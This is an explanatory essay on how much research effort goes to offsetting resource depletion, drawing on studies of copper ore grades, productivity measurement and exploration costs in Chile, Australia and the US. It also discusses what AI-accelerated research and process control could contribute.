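# How much AI-accelerated research would go to offsetting resource depletion

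## What it means for depletion to absorb research

Resource depletion is the loss of the easiest part of a resource through use, so that the next unit takes more effort to obtain. Miners usually dig the rich, accessible ore first, oil companies start with the fields that flow most freely, and farmers who pump an aquifer faster than rain refills it have to lift the water a little further every year. Industries respond by developing better methods, so some of the world's research and engineering goes to keeping output and costs where they already are. That share matters more as AI systems take on research work. Under automated research, where AI systems do most of the work, the amount of research would no longer depend on the number of human researchers, and the extra effort could go into new things or into offsetting depletion.

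A hypothetical copper mine digs and mills 10 million tonnes of rock a year. The rock is 1 percent copper, so the mine sells 100,000 tonnes of copper, ignoring processing losses. Ten years later the best ore is gone, the rock is 0.9 percent copper, and the same 10 million tonnes yield only 90,000 tonnes of copper. To produce 100,000 tonnes again, the mine must process 11.1 million tonnes of rock. To do that at the old cost per tonne of copper, its engineers must cut the cost of handling each tonne of rock by a tenth. If they manage this with larger trucks and a more efficient mill, output and costs will be the same as they were ten years earlier. The engineering improvements will have only offset the decline in the ore, so they won't show up in either figure.

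### Getting worse without running out

Ore grade is the share of the wanted metal in the rock. A falling grade does not mean that copper is about to run out. The US Geological Survey, the federal agency that tracks mineral supply, distinguishes resources from reserves. USGS (2026) defines a resource as any natural concentration of a material that companies can extract economically now or might be able to extract later. Reserves are only the part that they could extract at a profit with the technology and prices at the time of the estimate.

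USGS describes reserves as a "working inventory", because mining companies explore only as much ground as their business needs. World copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Mines have produced about 712 million tonnes since then, yet estimated reserves in 2024 were 980 million. *Copper* (Flanagan 2026), the agency's yearly summary for the metal, gives 1.5 billion tonnes in identified resources and an estimated 3.5 billion in undiscovered deposits, both as of 2015.

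Reserves can easily grow while the ore gets worse. They rise when a new process or a higher price makes poorer rock worth mining, so the copper figures are good evidence that the offsetting effort has succeeded but give almost no indication of how much effort it took. Poorer ore can still hurt production. Flanagan lists lower ore grades at several US mines, along with shutdowns at the plants that concentrate the ore, among the factors that affected copper production in 2025, when US mine output fell by 5 percent.

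The economist Adelman, in *Mineral depletion, with special reference to petroleum*, called mineral resources inexhaustible. On this view, the economic problem is the cost of adding to reserves year after year, and scarcity is the uncertain result of a tug-of-war between diminishing returns and increasing knowledge. Lindholt's *The tug-of-war between resource depletion and technological change* modeled the cost of finding new oil in eight regions from 1981 to 2009, using cumulative R&D spending to represent technology and cumulative production to represent depletion. Technology more than offset depletion in almost all regions until around the mid-1990s, but depletion outweighed technology over the last decade of the data. Copper's long record of reserve growth therefore shows that knowledge has outpaced depletion so far, but doesn't guarantee that it will continue to.

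Research that offsets depletion is maintenance research, meaning research that keeps output or productivity from falling. Agricultural economists have done the most to define the term. Sparger, Norton and colleagues (2013), in *Is the share of agricultural maintenance research rising in the United States?*, describe it as research that replaces deteriorated knowledge to prevent a decline in productivity. Frontier-widening research, by contrast, increases output, lowers cost or creates a new product.

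### Three ways to measure the burden

Suppose the invented mine belongs to a company that publishes everything about itself.

A copper company might employ 20 researchers, with five working on getting the same amount of copper from poorer ore and the other 15 on new alloys and new uses for the metal. Its maintenance share, the fraction of all its research that is maintenance research, would be 25 percent. Estimating the share for a real sector requires asking the scientists. The project behind *Evaluation of the importance and magnitude of agricultural maintenance research* began with questionnaires asking scientists at the US state agricultural experiment stations for examples of maintenance research and for their annual research budgets. A later survey by Sparger and colleagues put the share at about 40 percent for US agricultural research. Such estimates depend on each scientist's own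 view of what the work is for.

One can instead measure the burden as a share of investment. The company spends $400 million a year on equipment and construction, and $240 million of that, or 60 percent, buys extra trucks, a wider pit and another grinding line that it would not need if the grade had held. The equivalent figure in oil and gas is nearly 90 percent, according to *Declines in output from existing oil and gas fields have gathered speed*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA).

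The remaining way is to compare growth rates of total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all measured inputs together, such as labour, capital and materials. (Australian sources call it multifactor productivity.) Suppose better technology alone would raise the company's total factor productivity by 2 percent a year, but worsening rock lowers that growth by 1.5 percentage points. Those 1.5 points are the depletion drag. The drag is 75 percent of the growth that technology would otherwise have given, which leaves growth of half a percent a year in the company's accounts.

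That makes one company with burdens of 25, 60 and 75 percent, and all three figures are right.

Argus Media's *Higher spending needed to maintain oil, gas output* (2025) gives the IEA's estimate that companies have spent around $500 billion a year since 2019 on offsetting the natural decline of their fields. This is the largest investment figure that people quote and the easiest to misuse, because it sounds like spending on innovation but goes mostly to steel, cement, rig hire and crews. An oil company can replace its lost output with no research, by drilling the same kind of well that it drilled last year. Research budgets are much smaller. The three fossil-fuel companies at the top of the list in the IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* are PetroChina, with an average research budget of $2.9 billion a year over 2022 to 2024, Sinopec with $1.7 billion and Saudi Aramco with $1.3 billion.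 Together they spent a little over 1 percent of $500 billion. All listed companies in energy supply, including those in renewables and electricity grids, spent only about $80 billion on research in 2024.

This comparison understates how much research is included in drilling spending. Oil and gas companies spend a low share of their revenue on R&D, and the IEA describes the sector as often a customer of technology as much as an innovator. Part of what they pay for a drill bit or a rig covers someone else's research. That part can't be separated out using company accounts, because firms do not itemise R&D by technology in public filings. Still, even with a large increase in the supply of research, most of the $500 billion would have to be spent unless the research made drilling itself cheaper or less necessary.

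A growth-rate drag of 75 percent means that worse rock offset three quarters of the technical gain, wherever that gain came from. It does not mean that three quarters of the company's researchers work on offsetting depletion. The improvement that made up for the worse rock may have come from a truck manufacturer whose engineers were trying to build a better truck, from practice, or from running a bigger pit.

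### Why productivity statistics miss the quality of the deposit

Statisticians do not observe total factor productivity directly. They work it out as a remainder, with a formula that Topp and Kulys (2013), in *On productivity*, a research note for Australia's Productivity Commission, set out roughly like this:

productivity growth = output growth − (s_K × capital growth) − (s_L × labour growth) − (s_I × growth in materials, energy and services)

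Each *s* is a weight, equal to that input's share of the industry's total income. The formula has no term for the ore. Statistical offices take capital, labour and materials from the national accounts, which omit the deposit because the mine does not buy its ore grade from anyone. In the invented mine, output and measured inputs are the same after ten years, so the formula gives zero productivity growth, even though the same crew and capital now handle 11 percent more rock.

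The repair looks simple enough. Topp and Kulys add a resource input *R*, with its own weight:

productivity growth = (everything above) − (s_R × growth in the resource input)

Growth accounting treats a decline in the quality of an input as a decline in its quantity, so the mine's resource input has shrunk by a tenth. Subtracting this negative growth raises productivity growth by an amount that depends on the weight s_R. If output is just rock times grade, a weight of 1 is appropriate and the formula gives the full 11 percent. If the statistician decides that the deposit contributes 30 percent of the industry's income and sets the weight at 0.3, the answer is about 3 percent. Choosing the weight is hard because these inputs are generally not traded and so have no market price to base it on. Topp and Kulys call the adjustment "easier said than done".

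The official figure for productivity growth in Australian mining from 1974-75 to 2006-07 was 0.01 percent a year. Topp and Kulys compare it with two studies that adjusted for depletion over the same period, which put the underlying rate of technical progress at 2.50 percent and 1.15 percent a year. Although one estimate is more than twice the other, dividing drag by technical progress gives about 99 percent for both. The ratios agree because measured growth is so close to zero that almost any positive adjustment would produce a ratio near 100 percent. For this industry, the drag in percentage points is therefore more informative than the ratio.

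The remainder also includes effects other than depletion. High prices make it profitable to mine poor deposits that companies would otherwise leave alone, and the Productivity Commission has pointed to a strong negative correlation between real output prices and measured mining productivity. Some of the fall in ore quality during a boom is therefore a choice, and a price slump can partly reverse it as the worst mines close. Timing also affects the remainder, because companies pay for new mines and ports years before the output arrives. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Introduction of Mining Natural Resources into Australia's Productivity Measures, 2012-13* (2014) reported that adding mineral deposits as an input made the fall in mining productivity smaller but did not eliminate it, and gave lags in new infrastructure as a possible reason for some of the rest. The bureau labelled the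 new series experimental and kept the old one in its core tables, at a time when there was no clear international standard to follow.

Traditional productivity measures do not count natural capital as an input, as Brandt, Schreyer and Zipperer noted in an OECD working paper, *Productivity measurement with natural capital* (2013). For Chile, De la Huerta and Luttini found in *The Implications of Exhaustible Resources and Sectoral Composition for Growth Accounting* that leaving out ore grade overstated capital's contribution to national growth and understated that of productivity. A country whose ore gets poorer does obtain less metal from each hour of work, and a productivity figure that leaves out ore grade measures that correctly, but it is a poor guide to what the engineers achieved.

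Researchers disagree about how far the hidden burden extends beyond mining and farming. Caron (2025), in *Eroding Natural Capital*, proposes the erosion of natural capital as an explanation for the decades-long slowdown in productivity growth across whole economies. Topp and Kulys expected the effect to be much smaller, if it existed at all, outside mining, agriculture and utilities, because no other industries rely so heavily on unmeasured natural inputs. The Australian mining figures are not enough to establish Caron's explanation, because even a very large drag on a small sector can have little effect on the national total.

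### Decay that is not depletion

Ore, oil and groundwater are clear cases of depletion. Extraction removes the best of the stock, and the stock does not come back on any useful timescale (an aquifer may refill, but often far more slowly than farmers pump it). Other causes, such as drought and government decisions, can lower productivity in a way that looks identical in the statistics. A drought lowers Australian farm productivity without depleting anything, and productivity usually recovers the next year. Measured productivity in Australian utilities fell when cities stopped building dams and turned to desalination plants, which need far more equipment per litre. Topp and Kulys attribute the switch partly to community opposition to new dams and partly to a shortage of good sites, and only the shortage resembles depletion.

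Evolving pests and a changing climate also absorb research, as poorer ore does, and they are large enough to need their own account. When ore gets poorer, the old mining method still works as well as ever on the ore it was designed for. A farming method, by contrast, can stop working even where the soil is no worse, because a fungus has evolved past a wheat variety's resistance or summers have become hotter than those the variety was bred for. *Is the Share of Agricultural Maintenance Research Rising?* (2009), an earlier Virginia Tech study, calls this research deterioration and traces it to biological, climatic and economic forces. An account of the research needed to maintain current output should include both deterioration and depletion but count them separately. Although a pesticide's effectiveness could reasonably be called a stock that spraying runs down, pests would keep adapting even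 if all mining stopped, so combining the two would inflate any estimate of how much research depletion absorbs.

Climate damage shows how large the second column can get. *Large increases in public R&D investment are needed to avoid declines* (Ortiz-Bobea, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) estimated how US farm productivity has responded to weather and to past public research, projected future weather with climate models, and calculated the research spending needed to offset the damage. Public farm R&D would have to grow by 5.2 to 7.8 percent a year from 2021 to 2050, compared with 0.5 percent a year from 1970 to 2020. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) gives the same team's alternative, a fixed extra $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion a year. Added to a 2020 baseline of about $5 billion, that would put roughly 31 to 43 percent of the enlarged budget toward offsetting climate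 damage alone. Long delays account for much of the cost, because in the team's model research has its greatest effect about 30 years after the spending.

### When one project does both jobs

A single research project can be hard to classify as maintenance or frontier-widening. Suppose the engineers at the copper mine develop a sensor that throws out barren rock before it reaches the mill, cutting the cost per tonne of rock dug by 15 percent. At a mine with a steady grade, the sensor would be entirely frontier-widening. At the mine whose grade has fallen by a tenth, about two thirds of the gain offsets the poorer ore and the rest makes copper cheaper than before. The engineers' work is the same in both cases, and they may not know which mine will buy the sensor. Much everyday industrial research is similarly hard to classify. According to the IEA, most corporate R&D goes to troubleshooting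 existing products and making incremental improvements to equipment already on the market.

The choice of model can also change how much research counts as maintenance. In the model that Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues use, past research adds to a stock of knowledge, each year's spending stops contributing after at most 50 years, and the stock determines the level of farm productivity rather than its growth. If spending stays constant for long enough, productivity stops growing. Under this model, a constant research budget is therefore all maintenance, including the part that funds scientists who would sincerely say in a survey that they are working on higher yields.

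## Mining poorer ore in Chile and Australia

Chile mines more copper than any other country, and its ore has been getting poorer since at least 2000. Real mines face one complication that the invented mine in the previous section did not, because no plant captures all the copper in its rock. The share that a plant does capture is the recovery rate, so:

tonnes of ore per tonne of copper = 1 ÷ (grade × recovery rate)

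At a recovery rate of 90 percent, producing a tonne of copper takes about 111 tonnes of ore at a grade of 1.0 percent and 185 tonnes at 0.6 percent. The same drop in grade requires more extra ore when the grade is already low. Going from 1.0 to 0.9 percent adds 12 tonnes per tonne of copper, while going from 0.6 to 0.5 percent adds 37.

### Where the extra rock goes

Crews have to drill and blast each extra tonne of ore and truck it out of the pit. To reach the ore, they must also clear away rock that contains too little copper to process. *Productividad en la Gran Minería del Cobre en Chile* (2016), a working paper by Chile's productivity commission and Cochilco, the state copper agency, reports that this waste makes up about 72 percent of what the country's large copper mines dig up. At that ratio, the 185 tonnes of ore needed for one tonne of copper come with about 476 tonnes of waste,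 for a total of about 660 tonnes of rock.

Mills then grind the ore to a powder. Most Chilean plants next use flotation. Workers mix the powder with water and chemicals and blow air through it, and the copper minerals stick to the bubbles and rise. The material that rises, called concentrate, goes to a smelter. Nearly everything else becomes tailings, a slurry of ground rock that the company has to store, usually behind a dam. Producing the same amount of copper from lower-grade ore therefore takes more grinding and water and leaves more tailings.

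Cochilco's *Consumo energético de la minería del cobre al año 2024* (2025) draws on a survey of 49 operations that produced 98 percent of Chile's copper. The national average ore grade fell from 0.75 percent in 2010 to 0.62 percent in 2024. Copper output rose by only 1.6 percent over those years, but the industry's energy use rose by 53.9 percent. The energy used to produce a tonne of copper rose from about 23.9 gigajoules to 36.2.

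Falling grades explain less than half of the 51.5 percent rise in energy use per tonne of copper. At an unchanged recovery rate, going from 0.75 to 0.62 percent requires only 21 percent more ore per tonne of copper. Much of the rest comes from the pits, which burn four fifths of the industry's fuel. Their fuel use roughly doubled per tonne of copper, from 6.2 to 12.3 gigajoules, and rose by 46 percent per tonne of ore. Cochilco attributes the increase per tonne of ore mainly to falling grades, but a lower grade does not by itself make a tonne of ore take more fuel to move. Deeper pits, longer hauls and more waste per tonne of ore raise fuel use, and Cochilco lists all three elsewhere in the same study.

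The pattern is similar at the plants. Between 2010 and 2024 the amount of copper they produced in concentrate rose by 28.6 percent, the ore they processed grew by 3.3 percent a year (about 58 percent in all) and their energy use rose by 89.4 percent. Each tonne of ore therefore took about a fifth more energy, which fits the agency's observation that the rock is getting harder. Using seawater also adds to energy use in a way that the ore grade does not reflect. Inland water is scarce in the northern desert, so many mines pump seawater up from the coast, often after desalinating it, and in 2024 this took 11 percent of the industry's electricity. Cochilco's *Proyección de consumo de energía eléctrica de la minería del cobre*, which looks ahead to 2034, again lists falling grades and harder rock among the causes of rising electricity use.

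Depletion in Chile therefore involves more than falling ore grades. A study that adjusts productivity only for grade will miss the effects of deeper pits and harder rock, while one that measures depletion by energy use will also count the energy used by desalination plants.

### What the falling grade cost Chile in growth

In a 2017 working paper for the Central Bank of Chile, De la Huerta and Luttini used growth accounting, with ore grade as an additional input, to estimate how much falling grades slowed growth in mining. Value added in mining (the value of its output minus purchased materials and services) grew by 0.69 percent a year. They estimated that productivity, physical capital and human capital (the skills of the workforce) together added 3.75 percentage points a year and that ore grade subtracted 2.96. These contributions sum to 0.79, a tenth of a point more than the reported growth,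 and the published figures don't explain the difference.

Dividing 2.96 by 3.75 gives 79 percent, but as with the invented mine, this is a share of growth, not of research. The 3.75 points include growth from companies adding trucks, mills and shovels, and from a more skilled workforce.

A different method gives almost the same figure for grade. The National Productivity Commission's *Productivity in the Chilean Copper Mining Industry* (2017) was the first major study by an advisory body that Chile's president created in 2015. Its staff fitted an equation to records from 26 copper operations for 2000 to 2014. In logarithms, it reads roughly:

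copper output = the mine's own level and trend + *α* × energy + *β* × labour + *γ* × grade + *δ* × ore processed + *η* × stripping ratio + a remainder

The stripping ratio is the amount of waste per tonne of ore. Energy use stands in for capital because it reflects only the equipment in use. The Greek letters are weights that the staff estimated from the data, and the trend is the growth of total factor productivity after accounting for the other terms.

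Processing more ore added 3.6 percentage points a year to growth in copper output, more energy added 0.9 and more labour 0.5. Falling ore grades subtracted 3 points a year and falling productivity subtracted 1. The stripping ratio had no effect. The mines more than made up for the poorer ore, mainly by digging and milling more of it. Better methods made no net contribution, because productivity fell.

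A decline of 1 percent a year is mild compared with other estimates. Using the standard method, which ignores geology, the same body had put the fall in mining productivity at 8.9 percent a year for 2000 to 2015. The choice of equation accounts for part of the difference. Copper output is by definition ore times grade times recovery rate, so once the equation includes ore and grade, the other inputs can explain little beyond changes in the recovery rate. Labour more than doubled over the period but added only half a percentage point a year to output growth, which implies a weight of roughly 0.07. Standard growth accounting weights labour and capital by their shares of income, so it counts most of the extra workers and machines as inputs that produced little.

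### Poorer ore or high prices

Chile's copper output rose by 19 percent between 2000 and 2014, while energy use rose by 79 percent, employment by 157 percent and the capital stock by 178 percent, according to the National Productivity Commission's *Large Copper Mining Productivity in Chile* (2017). Some of that capital was in projects that had not yet started producing. The rest of the gap is too large for geology to explain easily, and the commission mainly blames the price boom.

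According to the commission's figures, the copper price tripled between 2004 and 2012 and operating margins quadrupled, so raising output was more profitable than cutting costs. Companies kept poorer mines running, bought less efficient trucks and hired less skilled workers. Some hired contractors to cover for absent staff, under what the industry called "meat contracts". Companies also lowered the cut-off grade, the lowest grade that a mine sends to its plant, which reduces the average grade. The equation treats grade as determined by nature, so it attributes some of the effect of this decision to geology.

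The labour needed to move a thousand tonnes of rock does not depend on how much copper the rock contains. Among mines producing over 100,000 tonnes of copper a year, the median mine needed 26 hours of work in 2000 and 63 in 2014, while the best mine went from 19 hours to 22. The National Productivity Commission also compared 12 Chilean mines with seven foreign mines chosen for their good practice. In 2015 the Chilean mines averaged 67 hours and the foreign ones 30. The commission says that differences in haul distance, slope, truck capacity and grade do not account for most of the differences among the Chilean mines. Longer hauls probably explain some of the increase since 2000, but the best mine also got older and deeper, and it needed only three more hours.

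Other researchers also find that grade explains only a minority of the productivity decline, though they disagree on how much. Villena and Greve's *On resource depletion and productivity* (2018) treats depletion as a force that works against technical change and raises costs over time. Using data for 1985 to 2015, it attributes as much as 15 percent of the fall in productivity to ore grade. The Comisión Nacional de Productividad and Cochilco paper cites an earlier Cochilco study of 2003 to 2012, when measured productivity fell by about half. That study attributed about 30 percent of the fall to geology when it adjusted for grade, and about 42 percent when it adjusted for energy use instead. The higher figure would be expected if energy use also reflects depth and hardness.

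These estimates conflict less than they seem to. De la Huerta and Luttini's 2.96 points and the commission's 3 points are how much poorer ore reduced output growth each year, while the 15, 30 and 42 percent are shares of a fall in productivity. Three points is about a third of the unadjusted fall of 8.9 percent a year, close to the copper agency's figure for grade. The 15 percent is lower, but Villena and Greve's data go back to 1985 and so include the 1990s, when foreign companies opened large new mines and Chile's output nearly tripled.

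*Copper mining productivity* (de Solminihac, Gonzales and Cerda, 2018) found that labour productivity fell by 42 percent from 1999 to 2010, and attributed the fall to mining wages, electricity prices, copper prices and ore grade. It also reported a 30 percent recovery since 2010, while the grade kept falling. Productivity was still about a quarter below its 1999 level after that recovery. The commission's series for rock moved per worker was still falling in 2014, so the two studies disagree on when the recovery began. If the paper is right, the mines made substantial gains on worsening ore, which is hard to explain if grade was the main cause of the earlier decline.

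Geology may now be a larger cause of falling copper output in Chile. The country produced 5.415 million tonnes in 2025, or 23 percent of the world's mine output, according to *Cifras actualizadas de la minería* (2026) from Consejo Minero, the association of large mining companies. Output in the first five months of 2026 was about 196,000 tonnes, or 9 percent, lower than a year earlier, despite record prices. In Plusmining's *The questions raised by falling copper production* (2026), the economist Daniela Desormeaux attributes about two thirds of this year's decline to geological factors, such as lower grades and more complex minerals, and the rest to operations. This is her expert judgement, with no published calculation behind it. The national grade fell much more slowly, by an average of about 1.4 percent a year from 2010 to 2024, so if two thirds is right, a few large mines must have hit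 unusually poor ore. Juan Carlos Guajardo, who runs Plusmining, puts more weight on years of postponed maintenance, exploration and equipment replacement.

### Australia's adjusted figures

Adjusting for depletion raises productivity growth in Australian mining between 1974-75 and 2006-07 from almost nothing to 2.5 percent a year in one study and 1.15 percent in another. *Productivity in the Mining Industry* (2008), by Topp, Soames and colleagues, estimates the 2.5 percent by removing the effect of falling yields from measured productivity. Yield here means how much saleable product a given effort brings out of the ground. The study's yield index uses average ore grades for metals, the ratio of saleable to raw coal for coal, and a measure of how fast the fields flow for oil and gas.

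The 2.5 points are not comparable with the Chilean figure for copper ore because the index includes oil and gas fields. The index counts both a falling flow rate in an offshore field and a falling gold grade as depletion.

Topp and colleagues then also adjusted for the delay between investment in a mine and its output. A mine takes about three years on average to go from the start of work to nearly full output. With both adjustments, growth was 2.3 percent a year, so the delay hardly matters over 32 years.

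Depletion matters much more over a few years. Between 2000-01 and 2006-07, measured productivity in Australian mining fell by 24.3 percent. Falling yields lowered it by 24.2 points and the delay on new investment by another 8.1, while everything else raised it by 8.0. That gain is about 1.3 percent a year, well below the long-run rate of 2.3 percent. The researchers suspect that high prices, infrastructure bottlenecks and bad weather caused the remaining slowdown. As in Chile, some of the decline in yields was also a response to prices.

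The second large Australian study, *Multifactor productivity growth and the Australian mining sector* (Syed, Grafton and colleagues, 2015), covers 1985-86 to 2009-10. It found that productivity fell by 0.65 percent a year before adjusting for depletion and the delay between investment and output, but grew by 2.5 percent a year after adjusting for both. The gap of 3.15 points therefore overstates the drag from depletion alone.

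The adjustment for depletion relied on energy use, because a poorer or deeper deposit takes more energy to mine. Rising energy use can therefore stand in for worsening conditions that nobody measures directly. As the Chilean figures show, though, energy use also rises for other reasons, such as pumping seawater or replacing workers with machines. If the method counts that energy as depletion, it overstates both how much the deposits have worsened and how much engineers have improved mining.

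| Study | Industry and years | Unadjusted productivity growth, % a year | Adjusted growth, % a year | What the adjustment covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topp and colleagues | Australian mining, oil and gas, 1974-75 to 2006-07 | 0.01 | 2.3 | Yields, investment delays |
| Syed and colleagues | Australian mining, 1985-86 to 2009-10 | −0.65 | 2.5 | Energy use, investment delays |
| National Productivity Commission | Chilean mining, 2000 to 2014 | −8.9 (all mining, to 2015) | −1.0 (copper) | Ore, grade, stripping ratio, energy in place of capital |

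The Chilean row has by far the largest gap between the two growth rates, at 7.9 points. The gap can't all be attributed to depletion, because the commission's equation changes how labour and capital count as well as adding the ore.

Much of what offset depletion in Australia may have been the spread of existing methods, so the adjusted growth rate of 2.5 percent a year may overstate the contribution of research. Syed and colleagues used state-level data for 1990-91 to 2009-10 to divide productivity growth into parts. They found no statistically significant effect of technological change, which in this kind of analysis means an improvement in what the best operators can do. The significant gains came from technical efficiency, where ordinary operators move closer to the best ones, and from larger scale. However, 20 years of state data may be too few to detect technological change.

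### American copper mines in the 1980s

In US copper mining, productivity jumped while the ore barely changed. The country had been the world's largest copper producer for most of the twentieth century, but between 1970 and 1985 its mine output fell by nearly a third. Producers asked the government for trade protection in 1978 and 1984, and it refused both times. In the mid-1980s *Business Week* ran a cover story on the death of American mining.

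U.S. copper output rose by 72 percent, from 1.10 million tonnes in 1985 to 1.89 million in 1995. *Innovation, Productivity Growth, and the Survival of the U.S. Copper Industry* (Tilton and Landsberg, 1997) traces most of the recovery to labour productivity, which doubled during the 1980s. Average breakeven costs, excluding the cost of capital, fell from $1.04 a pound in 1970 to $0.70 in 1985 and $0.61 in 1993, in 1990 dollars. The country's known copper deposits hardly changed, apart from what was mined.

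New mines cannot explain this increase, because only two of the mines producing in 1995 had opened after 1970, and together they supplied 3 percent of output. Output at Morenci in Arizona, which was already operating, rose from 122,000 tonnes in 1975 to 404,000 in 1995. Closures are a more plausible explanation, because closing the worst mines raises the average without anyone working differently, and seven of the 26 significant mines producing in 1975 had shut by 1995. Garcia, Knights and Tilton (2001), in *Labor productivity and comparative advantage in mining*, report that research on this question attributes most of the American increase to innovation and technological change, and less to new mines or to a shift of output towards more productive mines. For Chile, where well over half the copper came from new mines by then, they gave better deposits a larger role but still found a substantial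 contribution from innovation.

Labour productivity is a weaker measure than total factor productivity because it also rises when companies add machines. Even so, the American case is hard to reconcile with the idea that depletion determines how fast productivity grows. The real copper price fell from $1.83 a pound in 1970 to $0.80 in 1985, and American companies had to cut costs or close. In the 2000s, by contrast, copper prices were very high and Chilean companies had little reason to economise. These two cases suggest, but don't prove, that miners' response to poorer ore depends heavily on whether the price forces them to act.

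### What research contributed

Flotation is the clearest contribution of research to copper supply. In the 1870s Chile produced half the world's copper from very rich ore. By 1905 its share had dropped to 4 percent because prices had fallen, the rich deposits were running out, and Chilean miners lacked the techniques to work the huge deposits of poor ore in the Andes. American companies brought new methods, mainly flotation, that made rock with 1 to 2 percent copper profitable. By the end of the 1920s the new large mines supplied 93 percent of Chile's copper and 17 percent of the world's.

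According to the Comisión Nacional de Productividad and Cochilco paper, the copper content of the ore fell overall from 25 percent to about 0.7 percent. At equal recovery, that means mining about 36 times as much ore per tonne of metal. Chile's peak output in the nineteenth century was 52,000 tonnes, and it now produces about a hundred times that. Research on flotation therefore counts as both maintenance research, because it offset the fall in ore grade, and frontier-widening research, because it contributed to the very large increase in output.

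Leaching helped for a shorter time. Some ores, mostly oxides, dissolve in acid, so a mine can heap up the crushed rock, trickle acid through it and collect the copper-bearing liquid. A solvent then concentrates the copper, and an electric current plates it out as nearly pure sheets. This process, solvent extraction and electrowinning, skips fine grinding and smelting. Tilton and Landsberg use it as their detailed example of the innovations behind the US copper industry's recovery. Oxide ore supplied 16 percent of Chile's copper output in the 1990s and a third from 2000 to 2014.

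Then the ore suitable for leaching began to run out. Between 2000 and 2014, the average grade of the ore that Chile's large mines leached fell from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and the recovery rate fell from 71 to 58 percent. As a result, the copper recovered from a tonne of leached rock fell from about 7.1 kilograms to 3.5. From 2010 to 2024, according to Cochilco, output from leaching fell by 41 percent as the oxide deposits it depended on ran down. Replacing the lost output meant going back to grinding and floating sulfide ore.

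Larger trucks and other machinery helped more gradually. Topp and colleagues list bigger and more automated equipment among the main offsets to depletion in Australia, along with the spread of open-cut mining and, in oil and gas, horizontal drilling. Much of the research behind such machines is done outside the mining companies. The National Productivity Commission found that suppliers and contractors account for 65 percent of mining employment in Chile, and the companies have handed over many functions to them. A mining company's own research budget would therefore be a poor measure of the research that sustains its copper output.

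Investment gives a clearer, though still rough, picture of the burden. Most Chilean mining investment now goes into existing operations, and Desormeaux says this spending is mainly meant to maintain output rather than increase it.

The formula at the start of this section implies a limit on how much grade decline AI systems could offset by helping to run a plant. If such a system adjusted the grinding and flotation chemicals minute by minute and raised recovery from 90 to 92 percent, the mine would need 2.2 percent less ore per tonne of copper. That would make up for about a year and a half of decline at the rate Chile's average grade fell from 2010 to 2024. A plant that lost no copper at all would produce 11 percent more from the same ore than one at 90 percent recovery, which would make up for less than eight years of decline.

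Mines have more room to improve by handling each tonne of rock more cheaply. If the Chilean mines in the commission's comparison had matched the average of the foreign ones, they would have cut the labour needed to move a tonne of rock by more than half. By comparison, falling ore grades increased the ore needed per tonne of copper by 21 percent over 14 years. Better scheduling of trucks and maintenance, by people or by software, could close some of the labour gap without any new mining technology. A process that makes a new kind of rock worth mining, as flotation did, could gain far more than either.

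Companies still have to introduce all of these in working mines. De Solminihac, a former Chilean mining minister, argues in the Plusmining article that innovation, automation and new projects can offset falling grades, and that problems begin when companies invest more slowly than the ore deteriorates.

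## Searching for new copper deposits

A copper company can look for better rock elsewhere instead of mining poorer rock more cheaply. Exploration is the part of mining closest to research because it produces information about where ore lies and how much there is. That makes it the most direct test of whether automated research can offset depletion.

### From regional data to a resource estimate

Explorers first use regional data, such as geological maps, chemical tests of soil and old drilling records, to decide where to apply for exploration rights. Some of this data comes from other industries. S&P Global's yearly review, *Copper Discoveries Lag as Industry Focuses on Expansion Over Addition* (2026), describes a joint venture in which Saudi Arabia's state mining company will look for buried copper using 90 years of underground data from the oil company Aramco.

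Crews then run geophysical surveys of the most promising ground, measuring properties such as magnetism, gravity and electrical resistance from the surface or the air. Many arrangements of rock could produce the same readings, so geologists have to judge which is most likely and choose targets accordingly.

To test a target, a company drills out a column of rock and a laboratory measures the copper in it. One good hole is only an "early indication" of a project's potential (Geoscience Australia, *Australian Mineral Exploration Review 2025 Significant drill results*, 2026). The company has to drill many more to learn the shape of the deposit. Geologists then estimate the grade of the rock between the holes and publish a resource estimate, which gives the total tonnage and average grade.

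The analytical work in searching for copper consists of choosing where to explore, interpreting surveys, picking targets and estimating the resource. It depends on measurements from surveying, drilling and laboratory testing, which are physical work.

### Fewer finds for more money

Copper explorers spent an average of $0.9 billion a year from 1985 to 2005, in December 2025 dollars. Their spending peaked at $7.8 billion in 2012 and is now $3.6 billion a year. These figures come from *Copper Exploration and Discoveries in Australia and the World* (2026), a talk by Richard Schodde, the head of MinEx Consulting. Spending is four times what it was 30 years ago and the number of discoveries has halved, so each discovery costs about eight times as much. A significant discovery now costs around $500 million, or about $100 per tonne of copper found.

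That is still small next to the price of copper, which reached $12,950 a tonne during 2025, according to the *Provisional Abridged Unaudited Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) of ZCCM-IH, Zambia's state-controlled mining investor. Explorers spend this money long before any copper is mined, but even at 8 percent interest for 17 years, the $100 grows to only about $370. AI that made exploration free would save copper users little directly. AI would help more by finding ore that is cheaper to mine.

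S&P Global counts 263 major copper discoveries (deposits with at least 500,000 tonnes of copper) between 1990 and 2025. The discoveries since 2000 hold less copper in total than those from the 1990s. The list includes none from 2025, although Angkico (2026) reports that copper exploration budgets reached a 12-year high that year.

Recent finds look smaller and rarer than they will turn out to be. S&P Global dates a deposit to the drilling programme that first found promising ore, but lists it only once its known copper passes the threshold, which can take many years of drilling. S&P Global (2024) listed 239 deposits, 14 of them from the previous decade, and the list two years later had 24 more. At the recent rate of discovery, most of those 24 must be older finds whose known copper had since passed the threshold. Ivanhoe Mines (2026) reported in July that its Makoko discovery in the Democratic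 Republic of Congo was still growing.

This bias is too small to explain the whole trend. The count of recent finds would have to rise to eight times today's figure for the cost per discovery to have stayed flat, but S&P Global's whole list grew by only a tenth in two years.

Companies have also shifted their budgets away from grassroots exploration, the search for entirely new deposits. Its share of global exploration budgets for nonferrous metals fell from nearly half in 1997 to 2004 to 22 percent in 2024, according to *Budget allocated to grassroots exploration at all-time low*. For copper, the share was 25 percent in 2025, while 43 percent went to exploration around existing mines. If copper's share was also close to half in the earlier period, grassroots spending has only about doubled while total spending quadrupled. Each discovery would then cost about four times as much in grassroots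 spending as before.

Geology probably explains much of that fourfold rise. MinEx Consulting finds that the average depth of the barren cover over new discoveries rose from 54 to 202 metres in the last 50 years. The average copper drill hole is now about 600 metres deep, nearly 50 percent deeper than in 2010. Geology may also partly explain the shift towards existing mines, since explorers have already found many of the accessible deposits.

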